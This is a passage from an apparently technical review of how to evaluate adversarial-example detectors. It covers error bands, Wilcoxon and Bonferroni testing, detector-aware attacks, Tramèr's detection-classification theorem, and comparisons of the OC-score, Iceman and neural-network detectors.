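| 90% of adversarial examples detected | 500 | 1.3 points | 87.4% to 92.6% |
| 5% of normal inputs flagged | 2,000 | 0.5 points | 4.0% to 6.0% |

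Both errors affect the detection rate at a given coverage, because the normal inputs determine the threshold. If the detection rate near 95% coverage falls by three points for each extra point of coverage, an error of 0.5 points in coverage adds an error of about 1.5 points in detection. The combined standard error is then √(1.3² + 1.5²), or about 2 points. Where the curve is steep, adding normal inputs may help more than adding attacks.

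These figures also help to judge the spread over folds. If a detector catches an average of 90% of the 500 attacks in each fold, sampling error alone should give a standard deviation of about 1.3 points between folds. A larger spread suggests that the models or the attacks differ between folds.

The formula requires independent inputs, and the 2,000 adversarial examples in each fold of the 2023 experiment are not fully independent. Devos and colleagues drew the originals for the four attacks with replacement, as random subsets of the same held-out fold, so the same original can be used in several attacks. On mnist2v4, a fold has about 2,760 examples, and two random sets of 500 would share about 90 of them. On covtype, a fold has about 116,000, and two such sets would share about two.

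When two attacks start from the same image, their results are related. This is especially likely for LT and Kantchelian, which both look for the smallest change that works. In the extreme case, if all four attacks used the same 500 originals and the correlation between detecting one version and another were 0.5, the 2,000 examples would give only as much information as 2,000/(1 + 3 × 0.5) = 800 independent ones. The standard error at a 90% detection rate would then be 1.1 percentage points instead of 0.7. Real overlap is smaller, but all four attacks also share the same ensemble and reference set, so if that ensemble is easy to protect, all four detection rates go up together.

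### Error bands on the curve

With several runs, there are two common ways to average a detection-coverage curve:

- **At fixed coverage.** Find the threshold that gives, say, 95% coverage in each run, then average the detection rates. The band is vertical. This suits an operator who will set the threshold separately for each trained model.
- **At fixed threshold.** Use the same threshold in every run, then average both coverage and detection rate. Each point needs an error range in both directions. This suits an operator who will keep the old threshold after retraining.

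Reporting variation at fixed coverage and at a fixed threshold can give very different impressions. Suppose a threshold of 4 gives 95% coverage and 80% detection in one run, and 90% coverage and 88% detection in another. If the two runs have identical curves of detection against coverage, detection at fixed coverage does not vary. At the fixed threshold, however, coverage varies by five points and detection by eight. Averaging at a fixed threshold also requires scores to have the same scale in every run. The OC-score always counts leaves, so a threshold of 4 at least means the same thing each time, but the output of a retrained neural detector can shift.

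Someone with only one run can still calculate a band by bootstrapping:

1. Draw a new set of normal inputs from the test set, with replacement and of the same size. Do the same with the attacked originals, keeping all adversarial versions of an original together.
2. Calculate the curve from the existing scores.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times. At each coverage, take the range that holds the middle 95% of the detection rates.

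This band covers sampling error in the test inputs. It leaves out variation from the training seed, the detector seed and the data split, because nothing is retrained.

The result is a pointwise band, which should contain the true detection rate 95% of the time at any one coverage. The chance that it contains the entire curve is lower, and would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, for ten independent coverages. Neighbouring points on a curve tend to move together, so the real chance is higher, but still below 95%. To build a whole-curve band, one measures each bootstrap curve's largest deviation from the original, in standard deviations, and makes the band wide enough to contain 95% of the curves in full. The pointwise band is enough for an operator who fixed the coverage in advance, but a reader who scans the plot for a place where two detectors separate needs the whole-curve band.

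### The error ranges in the KU Leuven papers

In the preprint, Devos and colleagues left the error ranges out of the main detection-coverage plots for clarity and put them in the supplement, as the standard deviation of the detection rate. They write in the caption that the ranges "corroborate the fact that OC-score is the most reliable".

A narrow band means only that a detector gave similar results each time, even if those results were poor. In the 2023 paper, isolation forest had an AUC of 0.50 ± 0.00 on mnist2v4 with XGBoost, so it did no better than chance in any fold. ML-LOO ranked examples backwards on ijcnn1, with an AUC of 0.04 and a standard deviation of only 0.01.

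A better detector also tends to have a narrower band, because a detection rate close to 100% has little room to vary. With 500 attacks, the sampling error is 2.2 points at a detection rate of 50% but only 0.4 points at 99%. The OC-score's band may therefore be narrower than its competitors' partly because its curve is higher. The bands also don't show how well a detector would handle attacks that nobody ran.

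It is unclear from the caption whether the standard deviation covers only the folds or also the three attack strengths averaged in each curve. If it covers only the folds, a narrow band shows that the results are repeatable. If it also covers the strengths, ambiguity would have a wide band because it misses stronger attacks, even if its results at each strength were repeatable. "Most reliable" would then be a more interesting claim, because it would include stability across attacks.

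The same problem affects the 2023 tables. Devos and colleagues state that the deviations in the main AUC table are over five folds, and these are at most 0.04. The table that separates low-confidence from high-confidence attacks has much larger deviations, such as 0.63 ± 0.21 for ambiguity on XGBoost, with no explanation. They probably come from differences between datasets. On XGBoost, the OC-score's eight mean AUCs have a standard deviation of about 0.04 between datasets, while its fold deviations are 0.01 or less. Its XGBoost deviations in the unexplained table are 0.05 and 0.03, which are closer to the deviation between datasets. So 0.21 probably means that ambiguity did well on some datasets and badly on others. A reader who mistook it for variation between runs would wrongly conclude that retraining the same model could make a useful detector useless.

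In the preprint, ambiguity's timing on phoneme is stranger still, at 0.0419 ± 0.137 milliseconds per input. Times can't be negative, so a standard deviation more than three times the mean suggests that a few measurements were very slow. The average covers 45 combinations of five folds, three types of ensemble and three sets of attacks. If 44 of these took about 0.02 milliseconds and one took just over 0.9, the mean and standard deviation would match the printed values. The median would then be about 0.02, close to ambiguity's average time on covtype and higgs. For timings, a median and a range are more informative than a mean and a standard deviation.

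### Comparing two detectors

When two detectors score the same inputs, the comparison should use the difference in each fold. Suppose a second detector has AUCs of 0.92, 0.93, 0.93, 0.94 and 0.91 on the five folds from the earlier example:

| | Mean | Standard deviation | Corrected 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0.940 | 0.016 | 0.911 to 0.969 |
| Detector B | 0.926 | 0.011 | 0.905 to 0.947 |
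| A minus B, fold by fold | 0.014 | 0.005 | 0.004 to 0.024 |

The separate intervals overlap widely, but A has the higher AUC in every fold, by 0.01 or 0.02. A hard fold lowers both AUCs, and its effect cancels out in the difference.

Published tables seldom allow this calculation. For GROOT on calhouse, the 2023 paper reports an AUC of 0.87 ± 0.02 for the OC-score and 0.85 ± 0.01 for ambiguity. If the two detectors' AUCs were perfectly correlated across runs, their differences would have a standard deviation of 0.01, and the corrected interval for the lead of 0.02 would just exclude zero. If the AUCs were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.022 and the interval would run from −0.02 to 0.06. The table isn't enough to tell which detector is better on that dataset, but the ten underlying AUCs would be.

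### Comparing detectors over several datasets

Researchers need several datasets to claim that a detector is better in general. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, treats each dataset as one observation. The folds only help produce a reliable score for each dataset, so the dependence between them is no longer a problem for the test. However, this makes the sample very small, with eight datasets in the KU Leuven papers.

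Demšar advises against a paired t-test here. A difference of 0.05 in AUC may not mean the same thing on an easy dataset as on a hard one, a single extreme dataset can dominate the mean, and with few datasets nobody can check whether the differences follow a bell curve. He recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for two methods:

1. Calculate the difference between the methods on each dataset.
2. Rank the differences by size, ignoring their signs. Ties get the average rank.
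3. Add up the ranks of the positive differences and, separately, those of the negative ones.
4. Compare the smaller sum with a table of critical values.

Demšar's example compares the AUCs of a decision-tree learner with and without tuning on 14 datasets. The rank sums are 93 in favour of tuning and 12 against. The smaller sum is below the critical value of 21 for the 5% level, so the difference is significant.

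On the 2023 results, the test favours the OC-score about as strongly as eight datasets allow. With XGBoost, the OC-score beats ambiguity on all eight, so the smaller sum is 0. If the detectors were equally good, the chance of a result this one-sided in either direction would be 2/2⁸, or 0.0078. With GROOT, the two tie on ijcnn1, so that dataset is dropped and the p-value for the remaining seven is 0.016. The tie exists only because the table gives two decimals. According to lecture notes from the University of Auckland, differences should not be rounded before this test, because ties reduce its power.

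The significance threshold should also depend on the number of tests. *Should we use the post-hoc tests based on mean-ranks?* (2015) stresses that researchers must control the chance of any false positive over all pairwise comparisons. The simplest way is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% level by the number of tests. Comparing the OC-score with four competitors on one type of ensemble gives a threshold of 0.0125. All four comparisons on XGBoost pass. On GROOT, the comparison with ambiguity fails, but it would pass under Holm's correction, which relaxes the threshold after each significant result. With all 12 comparisons over three types of ensemble, the strictest threshold is 0.0042, which no result on eight datasets can meet. Winning 23 of 24 comparisons is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because the comparisons use only eight datasets.

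To compare more than two methods, Demšar recommends the Friedman test, which ranks all methods on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ by more than chance. The usual follow-up compares pairs of methods by average rank. Benavoli, Corani and Mangili (2016), in *Should We Really Use Post-Hoc Tests Based on Mean-Ranks?*, criticise this follow-up because the result for two methods can depend on which others are included. For example, detectors with AUCs of 0.95 and 0.90 are one rank apart, but adding three detectors that score between them widens the gap to four ranks. Pairwise signed-ranks tests, corrected for the number of tests, avoid this problem.

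### Ten runs with new seeds

In *Shapes are not enough*, a particle physics study, Bechtle, Flek and colleagues (2026) repeated the training instead of the data split. They trained ten networks to pick out Higgs boson events from simulated collisions, using the same settings but different random seeds. They attacked each network with changes that barely affect the distribution of any feature or the correlations between features. For each run, they then trained a detector on normal and adversarial events and tested it on the attacks from the other runs.

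The attacks fooled the network they were built for on 89% of events on average. When most of the attacks came from other runs, about 70% of events fooled a network without a defence. After the detector removed the attacks it recognised, between 5% and 8% still succeeded, depending on the run. This narrow range suggests that the training seed matters little here, although the ten results share most of their attacks and so aren't independent. The researchers also don't report coverage with the range, and a detector could get the same figures by refusing many normal events.

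Their more original test concerns which normal events the detectors flag. For a second task, telling apart two kinds of particle jet, they counted how many of the ten detectors flagged each normal event. If every event had the same chance p of a false alarm in each run, independently, the expected number flagged exactly k times out of N events would be

N · C(10, k) · pᵏ(1 − p)¹⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of ten. With invented values of 10,000 events and p = 5%, about 746 events would get two false alarms, 105 would get three and 10 would get four. Bechtle and colleagues found significantly more events with two, three and four false alarms than this formula predicts.

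So some normal events look adversarial in run after run, which error bands don't show. If coverage is 95% in every run, each retrained detector could be refusing a different 5% of customers or the same 5% every time. The researchers suggest that the repeatedly flagged events share structure with real attacks. That is possible, but the test shows only that some events are harder to classify than others, which would be true of almost any classifier.

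They also ran the jet detectors on real collisions, which the detectors had not been trained on, and averaged the share of events accepted at each fixed threshold over ten runs. Even at thresholds above 0.8, the average stayed around 80%, nearly the same as for simulated events. But at high thresholds, the runs differed more from each other on real events than on simulated ones. A laboratory that deploys one of these detectors gets a single run, and the average doesn't show how much worse that run might be.

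### What to report

- The number of runs, and which of the five sources changed between them.
- The number of normal inputs, attacked originals and adversarial examples in each run.
- What every "±" means and what it covers: folds, seeds, attacks or datasets.
- The detection rate for each attack separately, at a coverage chosen in advance.
- How the curves were averaged, and whether the band is pointwise or for the whole curve.
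- Differences between detectors in each fold, with a corrected interval.
- For claims over several datasets, a signed-ranks test on unrounded scores and the total number of comparisons.
- The median and range of timings.
- The score of every test input in every run, so that others can calculate whatever is missing.

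## Do the scores hold when the attacker knows the detector?

In most of the tests described so far, the attacks were designed to fool only the model. A detector-aware attack, also called an adaptive attack, is designed to fool both the model and the detector. The detection rate measured on ordinary attacks is at best an upper estimate of the rate against an attacker who can do this.

### Why ordinary attacks overstate detection

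An input often has many adversarial examples within the limit δ. An ordinary attack finds one of them without regard to the detector, while a detector-aware attacker looks for one that the detector accepts. Write A(x) for the set of adversarial examples within δ of x, a(x) for the one that the ordinary attack finds, S for the detector score and t for the threshold. Among inputs that have at least one adversarial example,

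measured detection rate = share of inputs x with S(a(x)) > t,

worst-case detection rate = share of inputs x with S(x̃) > t for every x̃ in A(x).

Since a(x) belongs to A(x), the worst-case rate cannot exceed the measured rate. In the lender's case, an ambiguity detector with a threshold of 0.70 catches the smallest attack but misses the stronger one. An attacker who knew the score would use the stronger attack, so a test with only the smallest attack would not reveal this weakness.

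Running several attacks helps, provided the evaluator checks, for each original input, whether any of them gets past the detector. Suppose four attacks start from the same originals and the detector catches 90% of the examples from each. An attacker who can choose among the attacks succeeds on 10% of the originals if all four get past the detector on the same ones, and on 40% if each gets past on different ones. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), a set of guidelines for testing defences, recommends counting per input. The 2023 KU Leuven experiment doesn't allow this count because its four attacks start from separately drawn originals.

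A test whose attacks target the detector can also overestimate the detection rate, since the evaluator may have missed a better attack. Its estimate is usually much closer to the truth than one from attacks that ignore the detector.

### The OC-score

Neither KU Leuven paper reports a detector-aware attack. Even the attacks that Devos and colleagues call white-box don't take the detector into account. In the preprint's conclusion, they acknowledge that their method might inspire new ways to construct adversarial examples.

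Nobody seems to have since published a test of the OC-score against an attacker who knows the detector, although a small test in a paper on another subject would be easy to miss. Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani compared the OC-score with their own detector. They assume the attacker knows the type of intrusion-detection model and its features, but they don't mention knowledge of the OC-score when they describe the attacker.

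Theorem 1 doesn't show that the scores hold against an attacker who knows the detector, because it assumes that adversarial examples use unusual output configurations, which such an attacker has reason to avoid. Whether the attacker can avoid them depends on the input, the ensemble and δ. The AUC of 0.85 for GROOT on covtype suggests that some adversarial examples get ordinary OC-scores even when the attacker isn't trying to evade the detector.

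Tree ensembles have an advantage for evaluators because the prediction and the OC-score both depend only on the output configuration, and an ensemble has finitely many of those. An exact search could therefore prove, for a given input, that no change within δ alters the prediction and also avoids detection. The search would take a lot of computation, but it would replace an upper estimate with a guarantee for the inputs it covered.

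Attackers may also want the detector to raise alarms. The threat model of Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani includes an attacker who disables an intrusion detector by flooding it with irrelevant alerts. Coverage on normal inputs doesn't measure resistance to this attack.

### Re-evaluations since 2017

For neural networks, the record is longer and mostly bad for detectors. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner bypassed ten published detection methods. Another round of re-evaluations followed in 2020. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, writes that such re-evaluations completely broke many of the detectors he surveyed. Other defences have had the same problem, even after the 2019 guidelines. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) cites 13 later defences whose robustness turned out to be overstated.

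In their guidelines, Carlini and colleagues explain that the standard attacks were developed against earlier defences, so they may fail on a new one even if it is weak. They recommend assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep a small secret, but it should be easy to replace and impossible to extract by querying the system.

They also list signs that an attack is working properly:

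- Attacks that take many steps succeed more often than attacks that take one.
- A larger limit δ gives the attacker more successes.
- With a very large limit, accuracy falls to the level of random guessing.
- The detector-aware attack does better than every other attack, input by input.

If one of these checks fails, the attack is probably weak, and its failure is little evidence that the detector is robust. Passing them all doesn't prove robustness either, and according to the guidelines, the list doesn't replace thinking about the particular defence. Using varied attacks matters more than using many, because near-copies of the same attack tend to fail together. Releasing code and trained models helps others check the result. In one round of re-evaluations, the researchers spent five times as long rebuilding the defences as testing them.

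Carlini and colleagues call tests with ordinary attacks "of very limited utility" and see no justification for studying attackers who don't know about the defence. That seems too strict for an operator whose attackers crop and blur images, as in NIST's phishing case. But a detection rate measured with ordinary attacks applies only to attackers who don't know about the defence, and researchers who report one should state that limit.

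### A verifier trained on detector-aware attacks

Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026), in *Learning to Verify*, tested their own detector in the way the guidelines ask. They leave the original image classifier unchanged and train a second network, the verifier, to judge its predictions. The score is

S(x) = 1 − (the verifier's probability for the class that the classifier predicted).

The verifier starts as a copy of the classifier. It is trained on images that fool the classifier and are hard for the current version of the verifier, and it learns to give them their original labels. The researchers also make the hidden activations of these images resemble those of the wrong class, using patterns they call activation signatures. The signatures are used only during training.

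They set a separate threshold for each predicted class at the 95th percentile of scores on clean images, so that the system would flag about 5% of clean inputs. On test images, it flagged between 5.1% and 5.6%. They then attacked the verifier and four older detectors, each with a PGD attack that took its score into account. These are the CIFAR-10 averages over three training seeds, with 1,000 successful attacks per evaluation:

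| Detector | AUC | Detection rate at 95% coverage | Attacks that got past |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifier | 79.10% | 38.83% | 57.23% |
| Logistic regression on activations | 3.03% | 0.00% | 98.00% |
| Highest class probability (MSP) | 2.72% | 0.50% | 99.37% |
| Energy (uses all the raw class outputs) | 1.92% | 0.60% | 99.27% |
| Mahalanobis distance, simplified | 0.55% | 0.00% | 100.00% |

The last two columns don't add up to 100%, probably because the last one uses the class-specific thresholds. An AUC of 79.10% is 0.791 on the scale used so far. When Lorenz and colleagues tested attacks that ignored the detector, a Mahalanobis detector caught 52% of PGD images on the same dataset. The networks and exact scores differ, but the drop to zero is far too large for these differences to be the main reason.

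Vashagh and Razavi-Far also tested their method with parts removed. Without the training on detector-aware attacks, the verifier's AUC under PGD fell from 81.66% to 0.98%, and the share of attacks that got past it rose from 53.80% to 99.80%. The starting figures are better than the three-seed averages, so this comparison may come from a single run, but the effect is very large. This is probably because a verifier trained only on clean images remains close to a copy of the classifier, so attacks that fool one also fool the other.

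The signatures made detection worse. Removing them raised the average AUC on CIFAR-10 from 79.10% to 83.24% and reduced the share of attacks that evaded detection from 57.23% to 51.07%. The signatures did improve the verifier's accuracy on clean images.

Two other attacks with the same limit of 8/255 per pixel value gave almost identical results, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far take this as evidence that the verifier generalises to attacks it never saw in training. The evidence is weak, because one of the two attacks ends with the same PGD procedure and the other is closely related to it. An attack that instead limited the straight-line distance from the original image got past the verifier 95.63% of the time on CIFAR-10.

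That attack could change the image more, however. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values, so changing every one by 8/255 moves the image a straight-line distance of 8/255 × √3072 = 1.74, while the attack could move it by 3.0. On STL-10, a set of larger photographs, only 37.60% of these attacks got past. At the original size of 96 by 96 pixels, changing every value by 8/255 moves the image by 5.2, so if the researchers kept that size, the limit of 3.0 was the tighter one. The size of the change may therefore explain much of the apparent difference between kinds of attack.

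### GraphRectify

A detector that relies on hidden activations can stop working when the operator replaces the network. *GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) keeps the part of the old detector that combines activations from four stages of the network, and trains small adapters to translate the new network's activations. The old network still runs alongside the new one as a reference, so every prediction takes more computation.

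They tested this with four detector-aware attacks on three datasets and three changes of network:

| Detector for the new network | Average AUC |
|---|---|
| GraphRectify | 0.877 |
| New detector trained from scratch | 0.840 |
| Old detector without adaptation | 0.299 |

If an operator upgrades the network and keeps the old detector, that detector could therefore perform worse than random. GraphRectify needs enough data to work well. With only 1% of the training data for the new network, it scored 0.764, while starting from scratch scored 0.789.

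The paper gives no detection rate at a fixed coverage. If the scores followed bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.877 would mean a detection rate of about 50% at 95% coverage.

There is reason to suspect that a stronger attack would lower these figures. GraphRectify's AUC was 0.836 under the one-step attack, FGSM, and 0.912 under the attack with 100 steps. Going by the guidelines, we would expect the opposite. The longer attacks may have done more to fool the classifier and less to evade the detector, but the paper reports the classifier's accuracy under attack only as an average over all four attacks, so we can't check this.

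Comparing GraphRectify with the verifier experiments raises a more serious doubt about its scores. With the same limit on pixel changes, every detector in those experiments without detector-aware training had an AUC below 0.04 on CIFAR-10. GraphRectify was also trained only on ordinary attacks, yet its average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.915. Its design may be much more robust, but it seems more likely that it was tested against weaker attacks.

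### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Tramèr found a way to judge a detector's results without building a new attack. He proved that a robust detector for changes up to δ can be turned into a robust classifier for changes up to δ/2. For the detector, "robust" refers to robust accuracy with detection, which counts refusing a changed input as a success.

Given a possibly altered input x̂, the classifier works as follows:

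1. Run the detector and model on x̂. If they accept it, give the predicted label.
2. Otherwise, search all inputs within δ/2 of x̂ for one that they accept, and give its label.
3. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the system is robust on an original x for changes up to δ = 0.10, and an attacker moves x by 0.05 to get x̂. The search in step 2 covers everything within 0.05 of x̂. It must find an input that the system accepts, because x is in that range and the system accepts it. Any input it finds lies within 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.10 of x, where the system accepts only inputs that it labels correctly, so the classifier gives the right answer. The argument resembles a result about error-correcting codes, in which a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

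Tramèr also proved the converse. If a classifier is robust up to δ/2, then a detector that refuses every input within δ/2 of one the classifier labels differently is robust up to δ. Apart from the amount of computation and the factor of two, robust detection and robust classification are equally hard.

The search in step 2 is usually intractable for a neural network, so nobody would deploy this classifier. The theorem still matters because the construction needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that the main obstacle to robust classification appears to be a shortage of data rather than computing power, though he concedes that this is not certain. If he is right, a slow classifier far more robust than the best existing ones would be almost as surprising as a fast one.

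### Using the theorem as a check

To apply the theorem, one needs a detector's results at a single threshold. A cautious estimate is

robust accuracy with detection ≥ coverage + detection rate − 1 − the model's error rate on normal inputs.

JTLA, the detector from *A General Framework For Detecting Anomalous Inputs to DNN Classifiers*, had a coverage of at least 80% on CIFAR-10, with a model error of 5%. Its detection rate was at least 81% for changes up to a straight-line distance of 4.0. By the theorem, a classifier with a robust accuracy of 0.80 + 0.81 − 1 − 0.05 = 56% should then exist at half that distance, 2.0. The best one that Tramèr knew of reached 10%.

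He made this comparison for 14 published detectors, and 12 of them implied a classifier better than the best available. These are the results for detectors that have come up in earlier sections:

| Detector | Dataset | Limit for the detector | Implied accuracy at half the limit | Best classifier at half the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier class (Grosse and colleagues) | MNIST | 0.5 per pixel | 98% | 94% |
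| LID | MNIST | 4.2 straight-line | 99% | 72% |
| Density and uncertainty (Feinman and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 2.7 straight-line | 43% | 36% |
| Mahalanobis (Lee and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 20/255 per pixel | 81% | 59% |
| JTLA | CIFAR-10 | 4.0 straight-line | 56% | 10% |
| Odds | CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 66% | 79% |

Most of the original papers had tested only fixed attacks, and Tramèr treats those results as if they held for every attack. The check therefore shows that the figures probably wouldn't hold against an attacker who can adapt, not that the researchers measured them wrongly. The last column dates from 2021, and a small gap like the one for density and uncertainty could disappear as classifiers improve.

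JTLA's MNIST experiments set the attack limit too high. The attacker could change an image by a straight-line distance of up to 8.9, which is more than the average distance from an MNIST image to the nearest image of another class. The attacker could therefore often submit a genuine image of a different digit.

The check has other limits. It can't use an AUC alone, and it requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, which the usual measure for adversarial patches doesn't. A weak detector can also pass. With the class-specific thresholds, the verifier's results on CIFAR-10 imply a robust accuracy of about 30%, well below the 79% in the table's last row. GraphRectify correctly classified an average of 70.8% of inputs as clean or adversarial. If half of them were adversarial, its implied robust accuracy is about 27%, so its results pass the check despite the doubts about its attacks.

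The outcome for the OC-score is unclear. On covtype with XGBoost, its AUC rounds to 1.00, which guarantees a detection rate of at least 90% at 95% coverage. The model's error rate was about 11%. If the same detection rate held for every attack, the theorem would imply a classifier that is right at least 74% of the time under attacks that make changes half as large. GROOT was right 69% of the time on covtype without any attack. But GROOT was trained to withstand much larger changes, which lowered its accuracy, so an ensemble trained to withstand small changes would be a fairer comparison.

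## Which comparisons between detectors can be relied on?

Even against attackers who don't know about the detectors, a comparison can favour one detector for reasons that have little to do with its score. A fair comparison meets seven conditions:

| Condition | What can happen without it |
|---|---|
| Same model, normal inputs and successful attacks | One detector gets an easier task |
| Same knowledge of attacks | A detector trained on the test attack beats one that has never seen an attack |
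| Thresholds fixed on separate data | The threshold fits the test inputs better than it would fit new ones |
| Equal tuning | The new detector runs at its best settings and its rivals at poor ones |
| Equal coverage | A detector catches more attacks only because it refuses more normal inputs |
| Results for each attack and for the worst one | A good average hides an attack that always works |
| Replication by others | The result depends on choices that suited the new detector |

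The first condition specifies successful attacks because many attempts leave the prediction correct. Suppose an attack changes the prediction on 300 of 500 inputs, and a detector flags 290 of those 300 and 10 of the other 200. Its detection rate is 97% on successful attacks but 60% on all 500 attempts. A detector that reacts to any alteration could score higher on all attempts without catching any more wrong predictions.

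The first condition has to change when attackers know about the detector and try to evade it. An example built to evade one detector is unfairly hard for that detector and may be easy for the others, so each detector needs its own attack, with the same limit on changes to the input and the same amount of computation.

Tuning can raise a detector's reported result even when the settings make no real difference. If researchers try 20 settings and each result has an independent random error with a standard deviation of two percentage points, the best result will be almost four points too high on average. Results on the same test set share much of their error, so the inflation is usually smaller, but a rival run once at its default settings gets none of it.

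### The KU Leuven baselines

The 2023 KU Leuven experiment meets the first two conditions. All five detectors scored the same inputs on the same ensembles, and none learned from adversarial examples. The main results are AUCs, which don't require a threshold, but the experiment is weakest on tuning.

Devos and colleagues ran isolation forest and LOF with the default settings of the scikit-learn library. Other settings, such as a different number of neighbours for LOF, might have worked better. The OC-score did not gain an advantage from tuning, since the only real choice it requires is the reference set. An operator who has never seen an attack would also struggle to find better settings for LOF, so the defaults are a fairly realistic choice.

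LOF also had less data, because the 2023 paper limited it to 20,000 training examples, about 4% of the 465,000 available on covtype. The paper lists four datasets affected by this limit, but electricity should be a fifth, because four of its five folds together contain about 36,000 examples. The limit probably doesn't explain LOF's low ranking, since LOF mostly did poorly in the preprint too, where it had no such limit.

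On XGBoost, LOF's average AUC was 0.61 and the OC-score's was 0.96, so better settings for LOF seem very unlikely to have closed the gap. On GROOT, the gap was sometimes small enough for tuning to matter. The OC-score's lead over LOF was 0.01 on covtype and averaged 0.03 on high-confidence attacks.

ML-LOO's AUC of 0.04 on ijcnn1 with GROOT means that its score separated adversarial examples from normal ones well, but usually gave the adversarial ones lower scores. Flagging low scores instead of high ones would have given an AUC of 0.96, close to the OC-score's 0.99.

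An operator would have to know in advance in which direction to read the ML-LOO score, and the right direction changes between datasets. On mnist2v4, also with GROOT, ML-LOO had an AUC of 0.86 in its usual direction. Even if someone chose the better direction for each dataset after seeing the results, ML-LOO's average AUC on GROOT would rise only from 0.48 to 0.67, compared with 0.94 for the OC-score.

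The experiment is good evidence that the OC-score beats these four baselines on these attacks. In their abstract, Devos and colleagues also call it "currently the best adversarial detection method for tree ensembles". Supporting that claim would require a comparison with strong detectors designed for tree ensembles, but the only baselines were two general outlier detectors, a confidence measure and a simplified method for neural networks.

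### Iceman

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani later compared the OC-score with such a rival, their own detector Iceman. It uses formal verification to find places where a small change leads to a wrong prediction, then flags inputs in or near those places:

1. Choose a budget E, the most an attacker can change any one feature.
2. Take each correctly classified example and consider the box of inputs within E of it. Divide the box into pieces until the ensemble makes a single prediction throughout each piece.
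3. Save every piece with a wrong prediction, called a counterexample region. Ordinary verification stops at the first one.
4. For each class, record which intervals of each feature these regions cover.
5. Measure a new input's distance from the recorded intervals, and flag it if the distance is below a threshold.

The distance depends on which features match, and ignores how far the others are from matching. Each feature i has a weight wᵢ for its importance to the ensemble and a set of recorded intervals rᵢ. For a small distance to be suspicious, the sum must count the features that fall outside their intervals:

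distance(x) = Σ wᵢ · 1[xᵢ ∉ rᵢ].

The honest loan application has an income of 0.40 and a debt of 0.70, and the budget is 0.06. Within the resulting box, the lender's ensemble wrongly predicts repayment wherever income is at least 0.42, so the recorded intervals are 0.42 to 0.46 for income and 0.64 to 0.76 for debt. The altered application (0.43, 0.65) falls inside both, so its distance is 0 and Iceman flags it. But Iceman would also flag an honest applicant with an income of 0.44 and a debt of 0.70. The method works only if few normal inputs fall in these regions.

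Recording each feature separately makes the check fast but loses information about which values occur together. An input can have an income within one region's interval and a debt within another's without lying in either region.

Colaco and Nadjm-Tehrani tested both detectors on four sets of network traffic, two of them from cars:

| Dataset | Ensemble | Budget E | OC-score AUC | Iceman AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
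| APA-DDoS | XGBoost, 50 trees | 0.0001 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| CIC-IoT-2023 | XGBoost, 25 trees | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| HCRL-Survival-Analysis | Random forest, 50 trees | 0.00015 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| CIC-IoV-2024 | Random forest, 25 trees | 0.005 | 0.38 | 1.00 |

The OC-score was slightly ahead on two datasets and failed on the other two. Iceman did well on all four, but it had an advantage over the OC-score, which used no information about the attacks. Iceman's regions come from an attack budget, presumably the one used in the test, and the verification tool that finds these regions also generated some of the test attacks.

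The researchers tuned both detectors' thresholds for the best performance and don't mention using a separate dataset to do so. The threshold affects the accuracies but not the AUCs. Each test had between 2,000 and 23,000 adversarial examples, so choosing a single threshold this way probably raised accuracy only a little. In practice, an operator without examples of attacks couldn't repeat the tuning, and Iceman's best thresholds ranged from 0.024 to 0.4997, so there is no obvious default.

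For the OC-score on APA-DDoS, the paper reports a true positive rate of 1.00, a true negative rate of 0.33 and an accuracy of 0.50. If "positive" meant adversarial, the accuracy would be the average of the two rates, 0.67, because each test used equal numbers of adversarial and normal inputs. The rates therefore probably describe how well the whole system told malicious traffic from benign traffic.

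Suppose that, of every 100 test inputs, 50 were benign traffic altered to look malicious, 25 were unaltered benign traffic and 25 were unaltered malicious traffic. Without any detector, the ensemble would classify all 25 malicious inputs correctly, but only 25 of the 75 benign ones. Its rates would be 1.00 on malicious traffic and 0.33 on benign traffic, with an accuracy of 0.50, the same figures reported for the OC-score. The paper also reports 7,552 false alarms on this dataset before Iceman's corrections, close to the roughly 7,000 adversarial examples.

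If this reading is right, the attacks on APA-DDoS caused false alarms instead of hiding intrusions, and the OC-score corrected none of those false alarms. An AUC of 0.50 would make sense if almost every input had the same OC-score. That could happen if traffic is so repetitive that a change of 0.0001 usually produces an output configuration already in the reference set. On CIC-IoV-2024, the OC-score's accuracy was 0.56, again close to the 0.50 expected without a detector.

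The claim that Iceman is 5 to 115 times faster also depends on how the researchers ran the OC-score. They used the full reference set and the slower version that stores each leaf number in two bytes. Using a 10% subset barely affected detection in the KU Leuven tests, but nobody has shown that a small reference set would be enough for network traffic. If the subset cut the OC-score's running time by 90%, Iceman would be between half as fast and 11.5 times as fast as the OC-score. The one-byte version would speed up the OC-score further for the two XGBoost ensembles, whose trees have at most 32 leaves. Iceman's regions also took between 33 and 155 minutes to build.

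### Older rankings of neural network detectors

Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models*, tested eight detectors on the same networks and the same kinds of attack, and counted only successful attacks. The results are now mostly of historical interest, but they show how much a ranking can depend on the test. On CIFAR-10, the average detection rates were:

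| Detector | Basis of the score | Attacks used in training | Coverage | White-box | Black-box | Worst white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Density and uncertainty | Last hidden layer | The tested attack | 90–100% | 46% | 34% | 0.1% |
| LID | Distances to neighbours | The tested attack | 75–100% | 67% | 89% | 0% |
| NSS | Statistics of natural images | PGD | 93% | 48% | 23% | 5% |
| Feature squeezing | Effect of simplifying the image | None | 95% | 44% | 48% | 0.2% |
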